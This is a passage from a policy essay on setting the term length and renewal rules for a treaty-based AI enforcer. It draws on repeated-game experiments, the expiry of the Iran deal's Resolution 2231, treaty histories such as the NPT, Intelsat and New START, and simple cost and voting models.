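Backward induction also assumes that each side is sure the other is selfish and calculating. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that without that certainty, cooperation can last for a while even when the end is fixed. If a player might be the kind that returns cooperation for its own sake, even a selfish player gains by behaving that way until near the end. Rival governments are rarely certain about each other's motives, so cooperation seems unlikely to collapse completely from the first day.

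### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

Dal Bó's experiment is the most direct test of whether a known end matters apart from the length of the relationship. The participants were 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played anonymously on computers for money and earned about $19 on average. No two students met in more than one repeated game, so nobody could carry a grudge or a reputation from one game to the next.

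In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of another round was zero, one in two or three in four. In the other sessions, the students knew they would play exactly one, two or four rounds. These lengths matched the average lengths of the random games, so at the start both groups could expect equally long games.

Dal Bó left out the first three games of each kind, when the students were still learning. The cooperation rates in the longest games were as follows.

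| Round | Random ending, four rounds on average | Fixed ending after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 10.6% |

The gap of nearly 12 points in round one matters most because the students then differed only in what they knew about when the game would end. By round four the gap had doubled. In the fixed games, cooperation in the last round was about as low as when students played only once (10.3%). The gap also widened with experience. Between the first game and the tenth, cooperation across all rounds fell from about 32% to 21% in the four-round games and rose slightly, from 40% to 46%, in the longest random games.

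An uncertain end did not guarantee cooperation either. When the chance of another round was one in two, both players cooperated in only 3% of rounds under the payoffs above, where the theory predicts that cooperation cannot last. Dal Bó also used a second set of payoffs, with 75 points for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection, which makes cooperation just sustainable at the same odds. Both players then cooperated in 19% of rounds. A later experiment, reported in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), supports the first finding. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, and where the theory ruled out lasting cooperation, it fell to low levels with experience. A mere possibility of renewal may therefore not be enough to sustain cooperation, and how likely renewal must be depends on how much the parties gain from keeping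 the arrangement.

Fixed endings do not always destroy cooperation quickly. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and then ran their own at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, all of the same known length of either four or eight rounds. In both versions of the game, mutual cooperation paid each player 51 and mutual defection 39. In the version that made cooperation easier, a lone defector earned 63 and the other player earned 22. In the harder version, they earned 87 and 5.

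Embrey and colleagues wanted to know whether people cooperate in longer games because thinking backward through many rounds is hard, or because there is more to gain. To separate these explanations, they calculated how sure a player must be that the partner will return cooperation before it is worth trying. In the easy eight-round game, two players who return each other's cooperation earn 408 points each. A player who always defects against such a partner earns 336, which is 72 fewer. Trying cooperation once against a partner who always defects loses 17 points. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if the player thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/(72 + 17), or 19%. The table gives this threshold for all four versions of the game, followed by the observed rates of cooperation.

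| Version | Confidence needed | Round one, games 1–15 | Round one, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

The two middle versions differ in length but need the same confidence, and their round-one cooperation was statistically indistinguishable. The extra rounds seem to have increased cooperation by making it more valuable, and the difficulty of the reasoning added little. In every version, cooperation almost vanished in the last round.

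With practice, most students settled on a plan to cooperate until a certain round, as long as their partner did, and then defect. If a partner plans to defect in round seven, the best reply is to defect in round six, so students should defect earlier as they gain experience. They did, but slowly. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down came only one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could still exceed 80% at the end of the simulation, although it was declining. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%.

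*Beliefs in Repeated Games*, an experiment by Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, supports the idea that people anticipate a fixed end. Players' stated beliefs about their partners' behaviour were generally accurate, and they expected that behaviour to change differently over time in games with a fixed end than in games without one.

Experiments on students playing for cents are weak evidence of how states decide whether to build weapons. Governments can negotiate, watch their rivals and ask their lawyers about the end date years ahead. They would also renew a mandate only a few times, so they would get far less practice than the students did, though good advice could make up for some of that. The most important difference is that no outside enforcer punished anyone in the experiments. The results therefore apply mainly to the voluntary help an enforcer needs, and to the last months of a mandate,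 when the enforcer's threats no longer deter. They give good reason to expect trouble close to a known end date, but little reason to expect a treaty to collapse from the start.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, shows how governments treated a real expiry date. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to lift UN sanctions. The limits were to expire in stages, and some of the UN restrictions ended after five and eight years, according to the UN. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015). Under its terms, all the resolution's provisions would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, and the Council would close its file on Iran.

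The deal's preface explains why the parties accepted this. The initial limits would give way to a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial programme for peaceful purposes, while the other powers gained confidence in Iran's intentions. Opponents complained that Iran could obey the limits, benefit from sanctions relief and then expand enrichment once the limits ended. That would be closer to lawful preparation than to the violations in the model, because the rules expired along with the means of enforcing them.

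The enforcement procedure, known as snapback, was designed to be fast and hard to block. Security Council Report's *Closed Consultations on the Invocation of the "Snapback" Mechanism* (2025) explains the steps. A party that believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal could first complain to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle the matter. If that failed, the party could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock. The Council then had to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Iran's allies could not use their own vetoes to stop it.

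The two stages add up to 65 days, so on paper the exposed period was less than 2% of the ten-year term. For a party that had already been through the commission, it could be only the last 30 days.

In practice, enforcement took years. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. A year later Iran began openly exceeding the deal's limits. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but then suspended it. The United States tried to invoke snapback that August, but most of the Council dismissed the attempt because the United States had already left the deal.

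The E3 kept sanctions relief in place and left snapback unused while they sought a settlement, even though Iran's breaches were well documented. Their letter of 8 August 2025 to the UN refers to more than 60 reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) over six years and puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium at more than 40 times the agreed limit. That stock included over 400 kg enriched to 60%, whereas the deal allowed 3.67%. The E3 may have waited partly because restoring sanctions risked losing whatever compliance remained. The resolution recorded Iran's position that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop observing the deal.

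The history is poor evidence that Iran waited for the expiry date, because Iran broke the limits more than six years before that date, after another party had left. The history does show that governments will not necessarily punish a violation quickly, even when everyone can see it and the legal procedure is short.

The approaching date changed the E3's behaviour. They opened their August letter with the October expiry and wrote that, without a robust new agreement, "we cannot let the relevant decisions of the UNSC" lapse. They offered to extend the resolution for a limited time if Iran resumed negotiations and addressed concerns about its programme, and threatened snapback by the end of August if it did not. They also had reason to act well before the legal deadline because Russia, an ally of Iran, would preside over the Council in October. Security Council Report explains that starting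 in August would let the process finish before then. The last useful date for action was therefore earlier than the 30-day rule alone implied.

Iran did not meet the conditions, and on 28 August the E3 notified the Council, as they announced in the *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025). Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months. Russia's first draft would also have suspended the Council's substantive work on the issue during the extension, which would have kept the E3 from using snapback. After several members objected, Russia and China removed the clause, but Iran still would not have had to do anything in exchange for the extra time.

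On 26 September the Council rejected the extension by nine votes to four, with Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia in favour, according to the UN. Lokmat Times reported that a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief had failed by the same margin a week earlier. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. That was three weeks before the resolution's expiry date.

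The parties then disagreed about whether the enforcement had taken effect. Paragraph 9 of the resolution cancelled the October expiry if snapback had already restored the old sanctions. Iran argued that the E3 had forfeited their right to use snapback by breaking their own commitments, and Russia argued that they had not completed the dispute procedure. If either was right, the resolution expired as planned. On 18 October, Iran declared that all the resolution's provisions had ended (Iran Watch, *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*, 2025). Iran, China and Russia took the same position in letters to the UN Secretary-General, according to Shafaq News' *Iran declares UN nuclear resolution expired*.

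Iran's Foreign Ministry also said that UN officials had no power to restore resolutions that had ended. Such disputes can weaken a sanction even if its legal basis is sound. Before the vote, Security Council Report noted that some analysts expected China and Russia to obstruct the committee and expert panel that would oversee the restored measures. That obstruction would make S in the model smaller than the resolution provided for. If an AI enforcer ruled shortly before its mandate expired, a state could likewise reject both the ruling and the enforcer's continuing authority.

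### Whether a deadline weakens enforcement or provokes it

The model predicts that an expiry date weakens enforcement near the end, yet the E3 held back for years and then punished Iran just before the date. Both can happen, because a government that can choose when to punish has a reason to wait until its power to punish is about to expire.

Suppose a government would gain 10 from imposing a sanction, after allowing for the risk of retaliation. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that talks will succeed, a result worth 40. If it can still impose the sanction after talks fail, waiting is worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16, so it waits. On the last date for action, it gets nothing if talks fail, so waiting is worth only 0.2 × 40 = 8 and it imposes the sanction.

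A violator that understands this expects leniency for most of the term, a greater risk of punishment shortly before the last useful date, and safety after that if the mandate lapses. Late enforcement deters only violators that still have something to lose from it, and it may come too late to undo what a state has already built. It came too late for Iran's uranium stock, much of which inspectors could no longer account for.

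The Iranian case supports the idea that a deadline can provoke enforcement, since the E3 cited the expiry as a reason for acting. But it is one case, and other pressures were strong. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel and the United States then struck Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors. The E3 might have acted that year even without an October deadline. The deadline also led the E3 to offer more time, which suggests that they would have preferred a bargain to imposing the penalty.

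Under an AI enforcer, much would therefore depend on who decides on sanctions. If the enforcer punished every proven violation on a fixed schedule, it would not save its sanctions for the end of the term, and the deadline would only weaken deterrence during the exposed period. If governments had to approve each sanction, they could delay for years, as the E3 did, even if the AI gave them evidence earlier.

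## Choosing the length of the term and when to change it

Deterrence weakens during the exposed period at the end of each term, so short terms weaken it more often. Long terms leave a faulty enforcer running for longer. A simple formula with invented numbers shows how the parties could balance these two risks. Treaty texts, a large sample of international agreements and the histories of a few temporary arrangements show how governments have chosen term lengths in practice, although none of those arrangements involved an AI enforcer.

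### A formula for the term

Each renewal places a burden, K, on the parties. They have to negotiate, they lose some deterrence during the exposed period, and they risk letting the mandate lapse by accident. If a term lasts T years, this burden averages K/T a year. The lost deterrence belongs in K because the exposed period is about equally long whether the term lasts five years or twenty.

The other cost comes from faults that only a review would catch, such as a clause that the enforcer consistently misreads. Suppose such a fault arises with probability h each year and does harm D a year until the parties correct it. It may arise at any point in the term, so on average it runs for half a term before the next review. The expected harm is then hDT/2 a year, and the total is:

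yearly cost = K/T + hDT/2

A longer term lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

best term = √(2K/(hD))

With K = 10, h = 0.05 and D = 16, the best term is √(20/0.8), or 5 years. The yearly costs of some other term lengths are listed below.

| Term | Renewals | Faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 2.5 years | 4 | 1 | 5 |
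| 5 years | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 years | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The parties need only rough estimates of K, h and D, because a term half or twice as long as the best one raises losses by only 25%. Annual renewal, though, would raise them to more than two and a half times the minimum. The best term falls to 2.5 years if faults are four times as likely (h = 0.2), or if h stays at 0.05 and K drops from 10 to 2.5. K might drop if, for example, the enforcer reached its rulings faster and so shortened the exposed period.

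K may depend on the length of the term. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compares a random sample of agreements and finds that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Negotiators have more reason to hold out when the result will bind them for longer. Governments may also put end dates in agreements that were easier to settle anyway, which would make the effect of end dates look larger than it is.

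Suppose each renewal costs 4, plus 1.2 for every year of the new term. A five-year renewal still costs 10, but the yearly charge is 1.2 whatever term the parties choose, so it should not affect their choice. Counting only the fixed cost of 4 reduces the best term to √(8/0.8), or about 3.2 years.

Reviews can also miss faults. If each review catches a fault with probability c, then on average the parties need 1/c reviews to find it, and it runs for T(1/c − 1/2) years instead of T/2. With c = 0.5 it runs three times as long, so the best term in the original example drops from 5 years to about 2.9. Even with this shorter term, the yearly cost rises from 4 to about 6.9.

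Shorter terms cannot make up for very poor reviews, and the parties would gain far more from improving the reviews. The formula assumes that faults are rare and that the parties usually fix one before another arises, which stops being true as c approaches zero. Suppose instead that a fault does 16 units of harm a year until the parties find it, and that further faults add nothing. If reviews catch it only 2% of the time, the harm and the cost of renewals total more than 16 a year whatever the length of the term, so the parties would be better off leaving the fault in place and not paying for renewals.

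The formula also gives the same answer when the stakes are much higher on both sides. If an enforcer guards a border, a lapse could start a war and a fault could lead to defeat in one, so K might be 1,000 and D 1,600. The best term is still five years, but the yearly loss is 400 instead of 4. At that level, the parties should ask whether to give the enforcer such powers at all. If a fault can do all its damage in a day, no practical term is short enough to prevent it, and they must rely on an emergency shutdown.

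### How long governments make their terms

Existing terms range from a few months to 25 years. The UN Security Council set up its peacekeeping force in Cyprus in 1964 for three months and has renewed it dozens of times since, usually for six months. Arms treaties run much longer, according to Finke's study of how they end.

| Agreement | First term | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years | Continuation until two years after a party gave notice |
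| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years | Extension for a fixed period or indefinitely |
| START (1991) | 15 years | Extension by five years |
| New START (2010) | 10 years | Extension by no more than five years |

The formula helps explain the difference. The Security Council meets all year and can renew a mission with one vote, so K is small, while conditions along a ceasefire line can change within weeks. An arms treaty usually takes long negotiations and then ratification at home, and the parties need time to do what they promised. START gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to complete their reductions in nuclear weapons, so a five-year term would have ended before they finished.

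A long term does not keep the parties' interests aligned. Several signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty broke its limits on warships, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave notice of termination in December 1934. The treaty ended in 1936, the earliest date its text allowed.

New START allowed only one extension. The United States and Russia extended it by five years in 2021, shortly before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two governments would have needed a new agreement to keep it going. A mandate for an AI enforcer should therefore say whether the parties can renew it more than once.

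The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied why states set end dates for their agreements. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) draws on a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN Treaty Series, signed between 1925 and 2004. More than half have a finite term. Her book *The Continent of International Law* reports that just over half of the environmental agreements have a finite term, compared with more than 80% of the economic agreements.

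She attributes this to uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning events and effects that the parties cannot foresee or control. For example, a harvest may fail, or an agreement may work differently from how its drafters imagined. In an earlier working paper with the same title as the book, Koremenos (2009) studied the 145 agreements then in the sample and found this uncertainty in 80% of economic agreements, 68% of security agreements, 48% of environmental agreements and 43% of human rights agreements. Economic agreements were the most likely to involve this uncertainty, and a high share of them have end dates.

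One group of coders judged the problem behind each agreement and a separate group recorded its provisions, so nobody could infer uncertainty from an end date they had recorded. This makes the link between uncertainty and finite terms more convincing. The sample shows what states chose, but it is much weaker evidence that finite agreements worked better than permanent ones would have. Most of the agreements also had far less at stake than an enforcer's mandate would.

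The surrounding law may also matter. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions significantly influence how long states make their agreements. One of Koremenos's own examples fits this view. The United States and Taiwan signed four food-aid agreements between 1957 and 1967 under an American law that Congress had originally intended to last only three years. They changed the list of goods as supply and demand shifted, dropping tobacco and tallow from some of the later agreements, and gradually made the terms more precise. An AI enforcer could work similarly, with a lasting treaty that sets the rules and a series of short mandates that set out the enforcer's powers.

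Koremenos rejects the idea that a permanent treaty is a more serious commitment than a temporary one. She was replying to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had measured the durability of American agreements by how long they stayed on the official list of those in force. That method counts a temporary agreement that ends on schedule as a failure, even if the parties have signed a successor. Koremenos also argues that states sometimes accept a permanent treaty because it requires little of them. She thinks the temporary coffee agreements of the Cold War arguably bound the United States more deeply than the permanent convention against racial discrimination.

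### What a short first term can teach

The coffee agreements are a useful comparison because they included enforcement. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas to raise and stabilize the price, and importing countries enforced the quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted quotas that would preserve their dominance, while many African states were producing more coffee every year and wanted room to grow. According to Koremenos, the dispute would have been intractable if the agreement had had no end date. Each side could accept the quotas for a limited time because it knew it could renegotiate them.

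The coffee exporters changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. The United States normally opposed price-fixing, but it also joined more readily because the arrangement was temporary. It feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours, and it lost interest after the Cold War.

An agreement can be what economists call an experience good, something whose quality buyers learn only by using it. An AI enforcer is an extreme case, because tests before signature could show how it handles invented disputes but not how it treats real governments with secrets to hide.

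Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, describes an end date as insurance for states that can't tell whether they will gain or lose from an agreement. Suppose one party will gain 10 a year from an enforcer's rulings and the other will lose 6, and neither knows in advance which it will be. Under a ten-year mandate, each party has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60. If they instead agree to a one-year trial and then adjust the rules so that each gains 2 a year for the other nine years, the party favoured in the first year will end with 28 and the other with 12.

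The average is 20 in both arrangements, but nobody risks a loss of 60 in the second. A party that dislikes risk should therefore prefer the second, unless the burden of renewal outweighs the protection it gives. Koremenos predicts, and finds in her sample, that states use finite terms more when uncertainty and their aversion to risk are high, and less when renegotiation is burdensome.

The favoured party in the example agrees to new rules because the mandate would otherwise lapse and it would gain nothing. If it could do well without the enforcer, it would ask for much more. States think about this when choosing the length of the term. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become stronger gives something up when it signs an agreement that is hard to leave. The growing African producers had this reason to prefer flexibility. State A in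 the earlier territorial dispute would have it too, while the declining state B would want the longest term it could get. A five-year term may therefore be a compromise between the states' ambitions rather than the result of a calculation about faults.

Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models how parties learn from experience how an agreement divides its gains. The less they know at the start, the more they should want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, weakens the case for such a term because it makes their experience harder to interpret. For instance, if violations fall during an AI enforcer's first two years, the threat of sanctions may have deterred them, or relations between the parties may have been calm.

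How much the parties learn also depends on how many cases the enforcer decides. An enforcer that gets one ruling in five wrong has a 93% chance of making at least one mistake in twelve rulings. A one-year trial with twelve rulings would therefore probably reveal a mistake, provided the parties can recognize one, but at two rulings a year they would have to wait six years for the same chance. They should also expect some mistakes from a good enforcer, since one that gets only one ruling in fifty wrong still has a 22% chance of making at least one mistake in twelve rulings. If the parties rarely break the treaty, they may learn very little from a short first term unless they also test the enforcer on realistic disputes.

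The formula gives a separate reason to make the first term short. A new system is more likely to have undiscovered faults, so the parties might assume h = 0.2 for the first term and 0.05 for later ones, which gives a first term of 2.5 years and later terms of 5. If they later replaced the underlying AI model, they would know less about the new one and should return to the shorter term, even if the enforcer kept its name and legal mandate.

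One term without a detected fault is weak evidence that faults have become rare. Suppose the parties think h is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.05. A 2.5-year term would pass without a fault 57% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. Even if reviews catch every fault, a term with none raises the probability that h is 0.05 only from 50% to 61%. The parties should therefore rely mainly on the enforcer's individual rulings and on tests when deciding whether to make the second term longer.

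What they learn may also lead one of them to leave. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models two parties who enter an agreement without knowing which of them it favours. They learn this gradually, for example through disputes, and either can leave at any time. A party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. The agreement may end too soon or last too long for their joint benefit. Clear precedents can end it sooner because they remove the uncertainty that kept both parties in.

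A fixed term would stop a party from leaving an AI enforcer's jurisdiction halfway through, but a disadvantaged party could still leave at renewal. Clear explanations of the enforcer's rulings would help that party see that it was losing. The parties would need those explanations to check the enforcer, so hiding them would be a poor remedy. It would be better to change the terms at renewal, as the coffee exporters did when they changed the quotas and kept the agreement going.

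### Calendar dates, computing time and trigger events

A calendar date is easy to verify, but the world may change faster than the parties expected. Finke contrasts AI, whose capabilities are growing exponentially, with the thinning of the ozone layer. Ozone damage grew slowly and roughly linearly, so the Vienna Convention of 1985 could begin with research and leave binding limits for later. He also cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Seven months is less than an eighth of a five-year term, so the leader could change several times before a renewal.

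The computational clock that MacAskill suggested in Forethought's essay would respond to this change, but if every term were the same size, each would end sooner than the last. Suppose the world's AI systems do 1 unit of computation in the first year and twice as much each year after that. A term of 15 units lasts four years, since 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. In the fifth year they do 16 units, so a second term of 15 units would last only about 11 months. To avoid increasingly frequent renewals, the parties would have to make each term larger than the last, which would require predicting the growth they were trying to allow for.

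A state could also manipulate a term measured in computing time, by running pointless computations to end the mandate early or hiding some of its data centres to prolong it. Neither tactic would change a fixed end date. Computing time is probably more useful as a warning that the parties should meet than as a rule that ends the enforcer's authority.

A treaty can also tie the end of a term to an event. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a joint project by the United States and allied countries. The project's opening arrangements are temporary, and members must replace them with definitive ones within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The deadline would be 2035 if AGI arrived in 2030, and 2045 if it arrived in 2043 or never arrived. An expert committee would decide, if necessary,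 whether a system counts as AGI. The note is unfinished and describes its details as almost certainly wrong.

The backstop date is valuable because a trigger may never occur, or the parties may never agree that it has. An event that nobody can predict has an advantage over a date because a state cannot time a violation to fall just before the term ends. Dal Bó's experiment, in which students cooperated more when they did not know which round would be the last, gives this some support. But the advantage disappears if a party can cause the event. A state that disliked the enforcer could stage the incident named in the treaty, just as Finke warned that someone might cause AI incidents to keep a limit in force.

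The parties could avoid this by letting a trigger start an early review without ending the mandate. The enforcer would keep its authority during the review, so a state that staged an incident would gain only a meeting. Sensible triggers include the replacement of the AI model, the first use of a new kind of sanction and a ruling that later evidence shows to be wrong. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that states reopen treaties when they learn something new about the legal and political consequences. They test this on investment treaties, where states can learn about those consequences from arbitration. Governments would learn from an enforcer's early rulings in much the same way, and a review provision would let them raise their complaints.

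Without a provision for changing the term, states would have to fall back on general treaty law. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, lets a party leave because circumstances have changed only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the party's consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. After so many predictions about AI, a state would struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen rapid progress.

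The draft treaty also lets some details change without renewal. Members need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and the project can change that threshold as it learns more about AI capabilities and as algorithms improve. An AI enforcer's mandate could likewise let a technical body update its detection methods during the term, which would remove one reason for very short terms. That body should not be able to change the list of sanctions, because the list determines how much power the parties have given up.

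### When temporary arrangements become lasting

Intelsat, the international satellite organization, began under interim agreements that its members had promised to replace. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia signed them in 1964. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and had a large technical lead. It received 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%, and an American company, Comsat, managed the system.

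The allies still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

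The allies accepted American control partly because the United States had committed to negotiating new terms. Talks began in February 1969 and continued through three full conferences and many committee meetings. The members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, took management of the system away from Comsat over a transition period, and included a procedure for members that wanted separate satellite systems.

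The interim agreements stayed in force until the new ones replaced them, so satellite service did not depend on meeting a deadline. The members needed a little over two years to agree on a text and almost two more to bring it into force. If an AI enforcer's mandate had a five-year term and renewing it took as long, the parties would have to start negotiating after one year, before they had learned much. They could avoid this by quickly renewing the mandate on its existing terms and setting a separate timetable for larger changes.

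The United States also had good reasons to keep its promise. It had expected the definitive terms to be less favourable, and it still wanted its allies in a system that served its Cold War aims. A state that had gained military security from an AI enforcer would have much more to lose from new terms. Intelsat is therefore better evidence that starting with temporary terms can attract members than that a dominant state will give up an advantage that protects it from attack.

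The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, began with a fixed term and later became permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed unlimited duration from the outset, but some countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy, did not want to renounce them forever before seeing how the treaty worked. They compromised on a 25-year term, after which the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

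Countries without nuclear weapons had some leverage before that decision, because the nuclear powers wanted the treaty to continue. They obtained a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Once the extension was permanent, they could no longer threaten to refuse another if the nuclear powers moved slowly. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document, but the treaty remained in force.

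That leverage had limits, though. Most countries without nuclear weapons also benefited from a treaty that kept their neighbours from building them, so carrying out a threat to let it expire would have harmed them too. Making the treaty permanent also did not keep every party in it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though many other parties still do not recognize that withdrawal. For an AI enforcer, the NPT's history suggests that parties who give up an expiry date should demand lasting powers to make corrections in exchange, such as the right of a majority to amend the rules, because promises of future action become harder to enforce once there is no renewal date.

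The European Court of Human Rights gained compulsory jurisdiction more slowly. At first, each government could choose whether to accept the Court's jurisdiction and whether to let individuals bring complaints against it. Many accepted for a few years at a time, including the United Kingdom, which first accepted in 1966 and then renewed repeatedly. In 1998, Protocol 11 to the European Convention on Human Rights made both compulsory for every party and removed the need for renewals.

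By then, governments could draw on decades of judgments. Each had also been able to try the system separately, because the Court would have stayed open to the others if one country had refused to renew. An AI enforcer with many parties could begin the same way, with each state accepting its authority for a few years. The method would not work for a treaty between two rivals, because neither would accept sanctions that the other had escaped. Governments also ended up with less choice, since one that objects to the Court's jurisdiction now has to leave the entire Convention.

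The European Union's freeze on Russian central bank assets became open-ended because many governments considered the renewals dangerous. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU immobilized the assets under sanctions that all its members had to renew every six months, so any one government could have released the money by refusing to renew them. In December 2025 the EU used an emergency economic provision to ban the return of the assets. The ban needed only a qualified majority and did not have to be renewed every six months. Hungary and Slovakia opposed the change.

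The risk of an accidental or deliberate lapse had made K in the formula very high, so a longer term was reasonable. But the majority also changed who had to agree, which it could do because EU law offered a second route with a lower threshold. Parties to an AI enforcer's mandate should look for such routes before they sign. If a state accepts the enforcer only because it can refuse renewal after five years, the treaty should require that state's consent to any decision to remove the expiry date.

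The parties can also lengthen the term in steps, from 2.5 years to 5 and then to 10, as they gain experience. If a step makes the term twice the best length, the formula gives a cost about a quarter higher than at the best length, and the parties can shorten the next term. An indefinite mandate is much harder to shorten, because a party that benefits from a fault can refuse to restore an expiry date.

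## Setting the renewal vote and its default

The parties have to agree in advance how they will decide on another term and what happens if they decide nothing. Badly chosen rules can let one party end a sound enforcer by itself, or let a few parties keep a faulty one running. This section uses invented numbers to show how large the effect is. The historical evidence comes from two United Nations bodies that investigated violations until Russia blocked their renewal. Human experts staffed both, and neither could impose sanctions, so they resemble only the part of an AI enforcer that gathers and judges evidence.

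### The choices

All the parties could vote on renewal, or they could leave the decision to a smaller board. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has a board of 35 countries and reserves 13 of the seats for those with advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of lessons from security treaties for designing AI agreements. A board is easier to convene, but a party without a seat may be subject to an enforcer it had no part in renewing.

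The renewal vote can require anything from a simple majority to unanimity. The commission that oversaw New START could act only if the United States and Russia agreed. The 40 or so governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, also decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists.

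The parties must also decide whether a state under investigation may vote, and when to hold the vote. An early vote gives the enforcer continuity and can precede the exposed period. A later vote lets the parties see more of the enforcer's work first, but by then some may have learned that it is about to rule against them.

Finally, the rules have to specify how to count parties that abstain or stay away, because this can decide the result. In June 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the global ban on these weapons, voted by 82 to 24 to let its staff name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018) lists 152 states as taking part, so 46 voted neither way. The ban requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and the decision passed with 77%. If it had required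 two-thirds of all 193 members, supporters would have needed 129 votes, and absence would have had the same effect as a no vote.

If the parties fail to reach a collective decision, the default rule determines whether the mandate lapses, as under a sunset clause, or continues until enough parties vote to end it.

### Ten parties and two defaults

Suppose ten parties vote independently, and each backs a sound enforcer with probability 0.95. If renewal must be unanimous, it succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the parties would lose a sound enforcer about four times in ten. If eight votes are enough, the chance of renewal is about 99%.

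Now suppose the enforcer is faulty, and each party has a 70% chance of wanting to end the mandate. If renewing the mandate takes eight votes, it lapses more than 99% of the time. With the same opinions but the opposite default, where ending the mandate takes eight votes, it ends only 38% of the time.

| Rule | Sound enforcer stays | Faulty enforcer ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ten votes to renew | 60% | Over 99.9% |
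| Eight votes to renew | 99% | Over 99% |
| Six votes to renew | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| Six votes to end | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| Eight votes to end | Over 99.9% | 38% |

With ten parties and a threshold of six, the default decides the outcome only if the vote splits five to five. With a threshold of eight, it decides every split between seven to three and three to seven, because neither side has enough votes. Parties that want a demanding majority should therefore argue about the default before the exact threshold.

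### Why real votes are not independent

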